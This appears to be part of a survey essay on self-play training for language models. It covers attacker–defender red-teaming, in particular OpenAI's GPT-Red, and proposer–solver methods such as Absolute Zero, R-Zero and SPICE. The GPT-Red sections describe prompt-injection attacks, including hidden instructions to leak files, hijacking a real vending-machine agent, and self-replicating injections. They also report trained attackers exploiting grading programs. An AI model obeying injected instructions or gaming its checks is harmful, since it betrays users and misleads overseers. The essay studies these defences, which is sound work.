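A strong attacker needs more than a willingness to attack. Against GPT-4.1, a Llama model with its refusals removed succeeded on 14% of HarmBench's harmful requests in a single message, whereas the trained 7B attacker succeeded on 69.5%. Training also narrowed the attacker to a few ways of framing a request, which may be why the defender remained weak against DAN's unfamiliar persona prompts. Two methods for keeping the attacker's token choices varied didn't solve this, because an attacker can vary its words while repeating the same strategy. *Learning to Attack and Defend* proposes rewarding new strategies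 directly, or adding attacks from outside the loop to the defender's training.

### What sharing saves

Sharing weights mainly saves memory, and adapters now provide most of that saving without requiring the attacker and defender to share trained weights. ABS's adapters add only about 1% to 3% to the size of the base model. Separate adapters also let a developer publish the defender and keep the trained attacker private. Neither approach reduces the human labelling that went into the seeds and the judge.

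Whether sharing weights also reduces safety is less certain. The Safety Self-Play experiments came closer to a controlled test than the comparison between ABS and Self-RedTeam, and they favoured sharing. For both Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral3-8B, more attacks succeeded when the attacker and defender were separate models. Learning to attack may sometimes help a model defend itself, which would explain this result. The better-supported drawback of sharing is that the attacker can never be larger than the defender or start with more practice. In AdvGRPO's experiments, a larger attacker and a more practised one each seemed to make the defender safer.

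## Does self-play make production models more robust?

Self-RedTeam, ABS and AdvGRPO trained only research models, with at most 14 billion weights. OpenAI has since applied self-play to production models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that the company trained with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. They call this the largest documented training run devoted to safety. OpenAI then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026.

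GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections, which make a model follow instructions from someone who has no right to give them. In a direct injection, the user types the attack, perhaps to make a company's chatbot break a rule that its developer set. In an indirect injection, the attack is in material that an agent (a model that can use tools such as a browser or an email account) reads while working, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the day's messages, one of which contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger.

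Prompt injections suit self-play better than most safety problems because a program can often check whether an attack succeeded, for example whether the agent revealed a secret number or ran a forbidden command. Self-RedTeam, by contrast, had to rely on a classifier to judge what was harmful.

### Turning ordinary tasks into contests

OpenAI already trains its agents on a large stock of tasks, such as searching the web, handling email and writing code. Wallace and colleagues turn these tasks into contests by interrupting the agent and letting an attacker edit something it is about to read. Each round goes as follows:

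1. The system picks a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly have written something, such as the body of an email or part of a web page.
2. The attacker receives a goal, for example to make the agent leak simulated private data. It usually also sees the user's latest message and the original text.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. The trial runs don't count towards the result.
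4. Programs and model judges check that the attack keeps to the rules. An invalid attack earns zero.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The validity check limits the attacker to realistic attacks. A criminal can put text on a web page but can't change how the agent's search tool works, so the defender would learn nothing useful from an attacker that won by altering the tool. The defender must also finish its task, which stops it from winning by never opening an email. Self-RedTeam's penalty for wrong refusals serves the same purpose.

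Testing attacks before submitting one helps an attacker a lot. Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries to a defender. It succeeded more often when it could revise one attack based on the results than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. GPT-Red can also write programs that test many variations at once. It often has access to the probabilities the defender gave to each token, which few real attackers would have.

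Even an exact verdict can be wrong. In some of the direct-injection tasks, attackers learned to exploit the checking program instead of the defender. For example, one developer's rule banned symbols and pictograms, and an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say such tricks are common. When one works, the defender loses points for a reasonable answer, so it may partly be learning to satisfy the checker.

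### Does a learning attacker help?

The paper's most direct evidence for self-play comes from smaller, controlled runs on direct injections. The attacker started from an internal OpenAI model designed to be helpful without refusing, and the defender was a smaller member of the GPT-5 series. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model instructed to attack, the same kind of model that could also query the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to attacks held out of training.

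This comparison is better than the one for Self-RedTeam because all three defenders faced deliberate attacks, while the Self-RedTeam defender that trained alone apparently saw only plainly worded requests. But the self-play attacker was more skilled than the fixed attackers and could also adapt as the defender changed, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages. Separating them would require a fourth defender, trained against a fixed attacker that had already been through self-play.

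During self-play, the attacker's success rate rose and fell repeatedly as the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. This could also mean that the two were going in circles. To check, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of both models at different points and matched them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every saved defender, including the oldest. An attacker going in circles would have forgotten how to beat some of them.

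Attackers that trained alone against a fixed defender did worse against new defenders and were more prone to mode collapse. Liu and colleagues had found a similar collapse in their smaller models. In their experiments, letting the defender learn kept the attacks fairly varied, but in OpenAI's preliminary runs with a single learning defender, the attacker still frequently settled on a narrow class of attacks.

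Wallace and colleagues therefore use a population of defenders that are robust to different attacks. Suppose there are three defenders, each with a different weakness. An attacker that always uses the same trick wins a third of its rounds, while one that first queries the defender to work out which it faces can win them all. This setup rewards attackers that vary their attacks.

Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many no longer worked, so the attacker had evidently learned to tailor its attacks to each defender. The result doesn't show how much training against a population of defenders reduced mode collapse, though, because there is no matching result for an attacker with only one opponent. For that case, they only describe their preliminary runs.

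### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained on the full range of tasks. Its opponents were past OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. The paper says in one place that they trained alongside GPT-Red and in another calls them a suite of past models, so it is unclear how much they kept learning.

GPT-5.6 wasn't one of these opponents. According to OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (2026), which accompanied the paper, OpenAI finished training GPT-Red first and then used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6 to train on. GPT-5.6 didn't take part in self-play, so its results are evidence about training on attacks from a strong model that did. Because the two models have separate weights, OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 without releasing GPT-Red.

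GPT-Red is a strong attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents. OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. An ordinary GPT-5.5 with a single attempt did about as well as the people, so much of GPT-Red's lead may come from being able to query the defender, as well as from training. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

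GPT-Red also successfully attacked an AI agent in real use. The agent, built by Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices and ordering stock. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

In one test, Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held one set of tasks from each area out of training, along with all of agentic coding, where an agent works on software with access to files and other tools. GPT-5.6 ended up resisting between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these tests. Some of the failures may be grading errors, but a large share of attacks still worked on the hardest one.

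The newest models resisted GPT-Red much better in the rebuilt competition. GPT-Red's average success rate fell with each release and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives what appear to be the exact figures, from an August update to OpenAI's safety documentation. The rate was 3.77% for Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

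The 4% can't be compared directly with the 84% for GPT-5.1. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red eventually succeeded, while the 4% is its average success rate over all attempts. If GPT-Red failed 25 times in every scenario and then succeeded once, its average would be 3.8%, even though it had succeeded in every scenario. Wallace and colleagues show that the average fell steadily from one model to the next, which is a real improvement, but they don't give the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red never succeeded against GPT-5.6.

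### How much credit does GPT-Red deserve?

OpenAI hasn't published results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so the closest substitute is the trend across models, which also differ in many other ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives scores on two older sets of known injections. In the first, attacks are hidden in connected services such as email. The second uses stronger attacks in search results and other tool outputs. The table shows the percentage of attacks each model resisted.

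| Model | Connected services | Search and other tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 91.0 |

The largest gain on connected services came with GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether GPT-Red helped train that model. The paper says early versions of GPT-Red contributed attacks to every production model since GPT-5.2, while the post says since GPT-5.3. If the post is right, most of the improvement on this test came before self-play contributed. The second test is better evidence for GPT-Red because the score kept rising through the releases that both accounts say used its attacks, though other changes to the models could also have helped.

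The link is clearer for one specific weakness. An early version of GPT-Red, an attacker trained through self-play, found that text imitating a model's private reasoning could make the model treat it as its own. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks, but after GPT-Red supplied examples, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. General improvements alone are unlikely to have produced such a large change on such an unusual attack.

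The benefit seems limited to attacks similar to those GPT-Red practised most. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red trained less on multi-turn conversations and on jailbreaks, which try to talk a model into giving harmful help. On a test that combines the two, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as its recent predecessors, according to OpenAI's system card.

It is harder to judge whether the added robustness made the model less useful. The paper says that the tests covered over-refusal but gives no results. OpenAI's post, also without giving figures, says that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected and suggests that it doesn't resist attacks by refusing legitimate requests. For agents, the usual tests of over-refusal would miss part of the problem. A user may tell an agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's document, and an agent with too much training against injections might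 ignore them. It would be useful to know how often GPT-5.6 ignores such instructions compared with GPT-5.5.

### Old attacks and new attackers

GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the competition. The grader recorded one success, but a person who inspected it found that the grader was wrong. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks that people had written against earlier models, which is a much easier test to pass than having those people attack GPT-5.6 directly.

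An attack that succeeds against one model is partly fitted to that model's weaknesses. In the experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one defender often failed on another, and this could happen even if the second was no more robust overall. Some of the human attacks would therefore probably have failed on GPT-5.6 without any extra training. The attacks were also stored, so the people who wrote them could not adapt them, whereas Ziegler's contractors could see what happened when an attack failed and try something else.

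In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue for testing defences with attackers that adapt to them, and show that stronger adaptive attacks get past existing defences. The team includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Part of their reasoning is that a developer has to publish a defence before anyone attacks it, so real attackers can study the finished product, and test attackers should be able to do the same.

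GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 only partly meet this standard. GPT-Red can query the model and revise its attack, so it adapts within each attempt. But its weights were final before it wrote the attacks used to train GPT-5.6, so it never trained against that model. In that sense the defender moved second. GPT-Red's low success rate shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red, but a new attacker might do considerably better.

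OpenAI's history makes this likely. GPT-5.5 also trained on attacks from an early version of GPT-Red, yet the finished GPT-Red broke it reliably. The fairest test of GPT-5.6 would be to train another attacker against it, starting from a model that had no part in GPT-5.6's training. The next best test would be to pay people for each successful live attack. Either test could still show that GPT-5.6 is much harder to hijack than GPT-5.5. GPT-Red's success rate fell sharply, and GPT-5.6 also improved on tasks it had never trained on, but neither result gives a reliable estimate of how often a new attacker would succeed.

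### Newer models and other companies

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's training scaled up the GPT-Red approach. In tests where GPT-Red again supplied the attacks, the card reports that the share of indirect injections the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The first figure matches GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of 3.77%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections.

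A low failure rate gives less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would get through at least once 98% of the time against Sol and 19% against Astra. In practice, failures probably cluster in certain tasks, so some agents would be nearly safe and others would fail more often than the average. For jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation, the Astra card uses a stricter measure, under which the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt up to a given number. The injection results would be much more informative if they were reported the same way.

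The card also drops the two older sets of known injections, on the grounds that recent models have saturated them. That is true of the set for connected services, but Sol still failed 9% of the time on the other set in July. A score for Astra on that set would have been a useful check using attacks from an older source.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests for Astra partly address the problem of using the same attacker for training and testing. Half of the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had not used in training, and Astra had high refusal rates on these tests. In multi-turn conversations, Astra improved on earlier models against attackers that OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training. These results suggest that Astra's robustness extends beyond the attackers it was trained against, but the tests covered only harmful requests, not prompt injections.

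Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which sells the models. TechRepublic notes that independent testing is still needed to show how well the GPT-5.6 results carry over to other applications. OpenAI did evaluate Astra with an outside company, Gray Swan, whose researchers led the competition study. OpenAI also publishes unfavourable findings. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that in September the company disclosed a new kind of injection that agents copied into their own emails and files, spreading it like a computer worm. OpenAI saw this only in simulations and plans to train future models against it.

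The finding fits what OpenAI said before GPT-Red. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) described using reinforcement learning to find attacks on the company's browser agent. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reported the company's view that such attacks may never be fully solved.

Other companies also train their models to resist attacks. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of adversarial training with reinforcement learning. They place Google's work on defending its Gemini models among earlier efforts whose attackers were either untrained or trained on a narrow range of goals. These are a competitor's descriptions and don't establish how either company trains its latest models.

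Anthropic has also reported very low rates of successful injection. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the company's results, covers a test of 19 scenarios by Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 18% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Even with 100 attempts, the rate against Mythos Preview stayed close to zero. These figures come from outside testers, so they are more independent than those from GPT-Red's attacks on OpenAI's own models. But without details of how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, it is unclear whether self-play contributed to the improvement, or whether a company could reach such rates without it.

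## Can a model find its weak spots by setting its own problems?

GPT-Red was rewarded when a defender failed. Rewarding a proposer in the same way would encourage impossible problems, which the solver always fails and learns nothing from. Most proposers therefore get the highest reward for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. As the solver improves, the old problems become too easy to earn much reward, so the proposer has to find harder ones, which the solver then trains on.

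The proposer usually also needs a source of right answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets them by running code, *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes a vote among the solver's own answers, and *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes them from documents. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* uses a reward model's scores instead of right answers.

### How hard should a problem be?

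Let p be the solver's pass rate, the share of its attempts at a problem that succeed. Absolute Zero's proposer earns

1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1.

R-Zero's proposer earns

max(0, 1 − 2·|p − ½| − c),

where c is a penalty for repetition. If a quarter of the questions in a batch are worded much alike, each of them loses 0.25. SPICE uses v = p(1 − p), the variance of the solver's passes and fails, and pays

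exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02).

In the simplest version of Language Self-Play, the proposer's reward is −V, where V is the solver's average reward on the problem. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, this is −p, where p is the solver's success rate.

| Solver's pass rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before the penalty | SPICE | Language Self-Play, simplest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
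| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.28 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.28 | −0.9 |

Absolute Zero rewards the proposer most for the hardest problems that the solver can still sometimes solve. R-Zero and SPICE reward it most for problems that the solver solves half the time. The simplest version of Language Self-Play gives the highest reward for impossible problems, so something else has to stop the proposer from writing them.

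Absolute Zero's proposer has a stronger incentive to avoid very hard problems than the table shows, because the pass rate is estimated from only a few attempts. Suppose the solver tries each problem eight times. If its true pass rate on a problem is 0.1, it will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. The proposer then gets no reward, so its average reward for that problem is 0.47, not 0.9. The average reward is highest, at 0.65, for problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

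R-Zero's "pass rate" measures how often the solver gives its own most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. With ten attempts it can't fall below 0.1, so the zero in the table never occurs. A question on which half the answers agree earns the full reward, even if the answers disagree because the question is badly worded.

Huang and colleagues justify the 50% target by citing a result that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current solver and an ideal one is at least p(1 − p) / 2β², where p is the solver's success rate and β controls how varied its answers stay. This lower bound is highest at p = 0.5. But the divergence could be far above the bound on harder problems, so the result doesn't show that harder problems teach the solver less. The result also applies to how often the solver is actually right, not how often its answers agree.

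An experiment with SPICE gives more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with different versions of the proposer's reward, keeping everything else the same.

| Proposer's reward | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero's | 48.2 | 30.8 |
| Same reward for any problem that is neither trivial nor impossible | 48.6 | 31.6 |
| R-Zero's | 50.0 | 33.9 |
| SPICE's | 50.6 | 35.0 |

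Aiming for problems of medium difficulty seems to have helped. The two rewards that peak at a pass rate of 50% did best, and the difference between them is small enough to be chance. Absolute Zero's reward did no better than a flat one, though it might do better with the coding problems it was designed for.

Even a problem of the right difficulty may not be useful. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, an October 2026 paper that adapts R-Zero to questions about images, argues that R-Zero's reward measures only how confused the solver is. A model that needs to learn to use a tool gains little from a confusing question that doesn't require the tool.

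### Running code for the answers

Absolute Zero's problems all come from a program, an input and the output that the program gives. Suppose the program sorts a list and returns the second-smallest number. With the input [3, 1, 2], the output is 2. By hiding one part of this triple, the system gets three kinds of problem:

- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Any such input counts, so [1, 2] would do as well as [3, 1, 2].
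- Induction: given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program. It must also work on inputs that the solver hasn't seen.

For the first two kinds of problem, the proposer writes only the program and the input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The gate rejects a program that crashes, uses certain risky packages, or gives different outputs when it runs twice. The solver's reward is grounded, meaning that it comes from something outside the model, so a model's error about what a program does can't become the official answer.

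The proposer also receives a few earlier problems and an instruction to write something different. The collection of problems starts with a program that returns its input. One model plays both roles, and training compares each output only with others of the same role and kind of problem, much as Self-RedTeam compares attacks only with attacks.

Zhao and colleagues tested the result on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. Their main claim is that a model trained on no curated problems beat the best earlier model of its size by 1.8 points. The two models were trained from different starting models, so the table below groups the results by starting model.

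| Starting model | Training | Curated problems | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | AceCoder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
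| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The best earlier model was Open-Reasoner-Zero. Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points lower when both started from the same model, and scored higher only when it started from the version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code. It is still impressive that Absolute Zero, which used no curated problems, matched training on 8,500 of them.

Practice on code also carried over to mathematics. Zhao and colleagues contrast Absolute Zero's gains of 10.9 and 15.2 points with an average of 0.65 for models trained on curated coding problems. Four of those six models began from an instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5 that already scored 37.0 in mathematics, so they had less room to improve. The other two began from the Coder model and are a fairer comparison with Absolute Zero's 15.2, but they gained only 3.6 and 4.6 points.

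The average score rose more for larger Coder models, by 5.7 points with three billion weights, 10.2 with seven billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, which started out weaker, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from SimpleRL's curated problems. This suggests that the method partly draws out skills from earlier training.

Zhao and colleagues got four-fifths of their improvement without training the proposer to find hard problems. When they trained only the solver and prompted the current model for new problems, the average score for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8 to 45.4. Training the proposer as well raised it to 46.8. Variety in the problems mattered more than training the proposer. The average fell from 46.8 to 43.8 when the proposer no longer saw earlier problems, and to 43.3 when the system used only deduction problems.

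Nobody reads most of the problems or the reasoning in such a loop. The Llama model once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and say the method still needs human oversight. One passage is weak evidence of a dangerous goal, but it shows that a grounded reward checks only the answer.

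### Voting on the answers

Many questions have answers that no program can check. R-Zero replaces the program with a self-consistency reward, which rewards the solver for agreeing with its own other answers to the same question. The proposer and solver start as copies of one model and then train separately. In each round, the proposer trains for five steps against a fixed solver and then writes 8,000 mathematics questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. R-Zero also instructs the proposer to give an answer, but doesn't use it. The solver then trains for 15 steps on only the questions for which three to seven of the ten answers match the label.

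The upper limit removes easy questions, and the lower one removes many that have no clear answer, though the majority answer can still be wrong on the rest. Without these limits, Qwen3-4B's average fell by 1.7 points in mathematics and 4.5 in general reasoning. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the same averages by 3.3 and 2.4 points.

Huang and colleagues trained four models for three rounds. They also ran a version with an untrained proposer, and Absolute Zero. These are the averages over seven mathematics tests:

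| Model | Base | Untrained proposer | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 52.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 27.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 36.6 |

Training the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero, at least for some models. With an untrained proposer, Qwen3-4B made only a third of the gain it made with a trained one, while Qwen3-8B made two-thirds. A proposer without Python to check its work may need more training before it writes usable questions.

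The models also improved on general reasoning tests, although all the training questions were mathematical. Huang and colleagues' published abstract gives this gain as 7.54 points for Qwen3-4B, but the scores in the paper rose from 26.3 to 31.2, a gain of only 4.8. For mathematics, the abstract gives a gain of 6.49 points, slightly less than the 7.4 in the table.

R-Zero also directly tests whether the two roles should share weights. With two separate models, Qwen3-4B's mathematics score rose from 48.1 after the first round to 49.1 after the third. With one shared model, it peaked at 47.3 after the first round and then fell to 45.6. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. If so, sharing weights may do less harm when the answers come from outside the model, as in Absolute Zero.

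*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (December 2025) introduces R-Few, which adds a small amount of human guidance to this kind of loop.

### Taking the answers from documents

SPICE gives the proposer a passage from the web and withholds it from the solver. The proposer writes a multiple-choice or free-form question and takes the answer from the passage. One model plays both roles, but the passage lets the proposer write questions about facts that aren't stored in the model's weights. In R-Zero, both roles can draw only on what is stored in the weights.

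A passage about the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon shows how the questions changed. Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later it generated one about an imaginary planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse, where the task was to find the distance to the star. Solving this requires using a proportion as well as the facts.

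Because the validity check covers only the format, a proposer can misread its passage and record a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they say that documents prevent errors from building up by anchoring each answer in real text. The reward does discourage many of these mistakes, because the proposer earns only 0.04 if the solver never gives the wrong answer it recorded.

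The researchers trained each model for 640 steps on 20,000 documents. They also ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero using their public code and evaluated all the models the same way. The table gives averages over 11 tests, seven in mathematics and four in general reasoning. The "fixed proposer" is a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that writes the questions but is not trained further.

| Model | Base | Fixed proposer | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
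|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 43.0 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 45.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

SPICE has the highest average for every model. R-Zero and Absolute Zero are nearly tied, although R-Zero was ahead in mathematics for all four models in its own paper. Qwen3-4B trained with R-Zero averaged 49.9 in mathematics in that paper and 45.0 in this rerun. Each paper compares the methods within a single set-up, so the ranking evidently depends on who runs the tests.

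The gains over the base models probably overstate how much reasoning improved. In this evaluation, the untrained OctoThinker-3B scored 44.3 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and R-Zero raised it to 74.5. In R-Zero's own evaluation, the untrained model scored 73.7 and training raised it to 75.0. Most of the 30-point gain must therefore come from something like learning to present answers in a form the test accepts. On GPQA-Diamond, a four-option test where guessing would score about 25, the same base model scored 3.5 and SPICE raised it to 26.8. These two tests account for half of SPICE's gain on OctoThinker-3B.

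Comparisons between trained models have less of this problem, but SPICE's results are odd in another way. On OctoThinker-8B, seven of its 11 scores match, to the decimal, the best score of any other method in the table. One of the seven is an average over 32 runs of a competition paper, where an exact tie is unlikely. The matches may be errors in the table, and another team should rerun the comparison before anyone relies on SPICE's lead.

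In a separate experiment, Qwen3-4B scored 43.9 with the documents and 40.7 without them, so more than half of its gain over the base model came from self-play alone. Although people no longer write the problems, they still choose the documents, and that choice affects what the model learns. With only mathematical documents, it averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning. With only general documents, it averaged 44.4 in mathematics and 37.0 in general reasoning.

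Liu and colleagues found better evidence that both roles improved. They saved a solver early in training and gave it questions from later proposers, and its pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they gave later solvers questions from an early proposer, the pass rate rose from 55% to 85%. The solver also improved more slowly when the proposer didn't train.

### Scores in place of answers

Language Self-Play applies the idea to ordinary requests, such as writing a letter or explaining a topic, which have no single right answer. One model acts as both proposer and solver. For each request, the solver writes several replies and a reward model scores them. The solver learns from the replies that score above the average for that request, while the proposer learns to write requests whose replies have a low average score.

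The basic game is zero-sum, unlike Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPICE, where both roles can do well on a problem of medium difficulty. A KL penalty discourages the proposer from writing meaningless text. To restrain the proposer further, the full version adds a score from 0 to 7 for the quality of the request and reply, given by a fixed copy of the original model. Both roles earn this score, so the game is no longer zero-sum. In some experiments without it, play eventually turned into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whatever they were about.

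The published examples suggest that the proposer's problems still drifted towards the impossible. After 500 steps, it generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. By 1,000 steps, it generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a 12-litre scuba tank, and by 1,500, a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The solver's answer included a warning that the submarine might be impossible, but it still gave a design and put the pressure at 100 metres at about 1,000 times that at sea level, when the correct figure is about 11 times.

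The first version of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, from September 2025, tested one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on the AlpacaEval benchmark. Ties count separately, so a model with no improvement would win about a third of the time. Self-play won 40.6% of comparisons, self-play without the quality score won 40.1%, and ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written prompts won 40.9%. Self-play therefore did almost as well without the human-written prompts, but all three methods still relied on a reward model based on human preferences to score the answers.

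After self-play, the win rate of the model already trained on human prompts rose from 40.9% to 43.1%. The gain came largely from open-ended conversation, where the rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, while the model got worse at typical chatbot requests. Self-play without the quality score lowered the overall rate to 40.0%. The paper at first claimed that self-play could beat training on data, but the self-play model in this experiment had received extra training. When both methods started from the same model, self-play did slightly worse. The abstract of the conference version drops the claim and adds tests in mathematics and coding.

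By 2026, researchers had extended proposer–solver training to longer and more interactive tasks. *Dr. Zero*, from January, trains search agents. It says earlier methods often did poorly on open-domain questions because they lacked varied data and tools. *LongZero*, from October, applies the training to long documents. The model must also write the document and keep it consistent with the question and answer.

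### Games whose rules name the winner

A game can avoid both impossible problems and unreliable judges, because its rules limit what players can do and determine who wins. *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* introduced a word game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker knows a secret word and, without saying it first, tries to get the defender to say it without realizing it. The defender tries to work out the word, and wins by announcing it correctly or loses by announcing a wrong one. If the players run out of turns, they draw. A program can judge the game by looking for the word.

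In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models to play the game against themselves, a method they call SPAG. Their open models couldn't follow the rules reliably, so the models first learned to imitate the winning side in games that GPT-4 had played with 30,000 words. They then played themselves for three rounds, using words drawn from the 50,000 most common in American English. The models trained only on the winners' moves, because training on losing moves made them unstable. The researchers also mixed in 52,000 ordinary instruction examples to preserve general skills.

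The table below shows the results for LLaMA-2-7B. The average is the geometric mean of scores on eight benchmarks, none of them about the game. The last column shows one of the eight, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | Average | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 32.48 |
| None, with a prompt to reason step by step | 50.05 | 38.73 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 32.74 |
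| Imitation and instruction examples | 51.20 | 34.03 |
| SPAG, round 1 | 51.69 | 34.39 |
| SPAG, round 2 | 52.19 | 34.73 |
| SPAG, round 3 | 52.58 | 34.94 |

Some skill carried over. After the third round of self-play, all eight scores were 0.6 to 2.0 points higher than after imitation and instruction examples alone. But self-play contributed only 1.4 points of the model's total gain of 3.4. On BIG-Bench Hard, asking the untrained model to reason step by step helped far more than three rounds of self-play.

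It's also uncertain whether competition caused the improvement. Cheng and colleagues tried self-play on two cooperative guessing games, Twenty Questions and Guess My City, and both lowered the model's average score. This fits their view that competition makes the difference, but Adversarial Taboo also covers a much wider range of words than a game about cities. Liu and colleagues point out in *SPICE* that SPAG uses only one word game and learns from stored games rather than as it plays.

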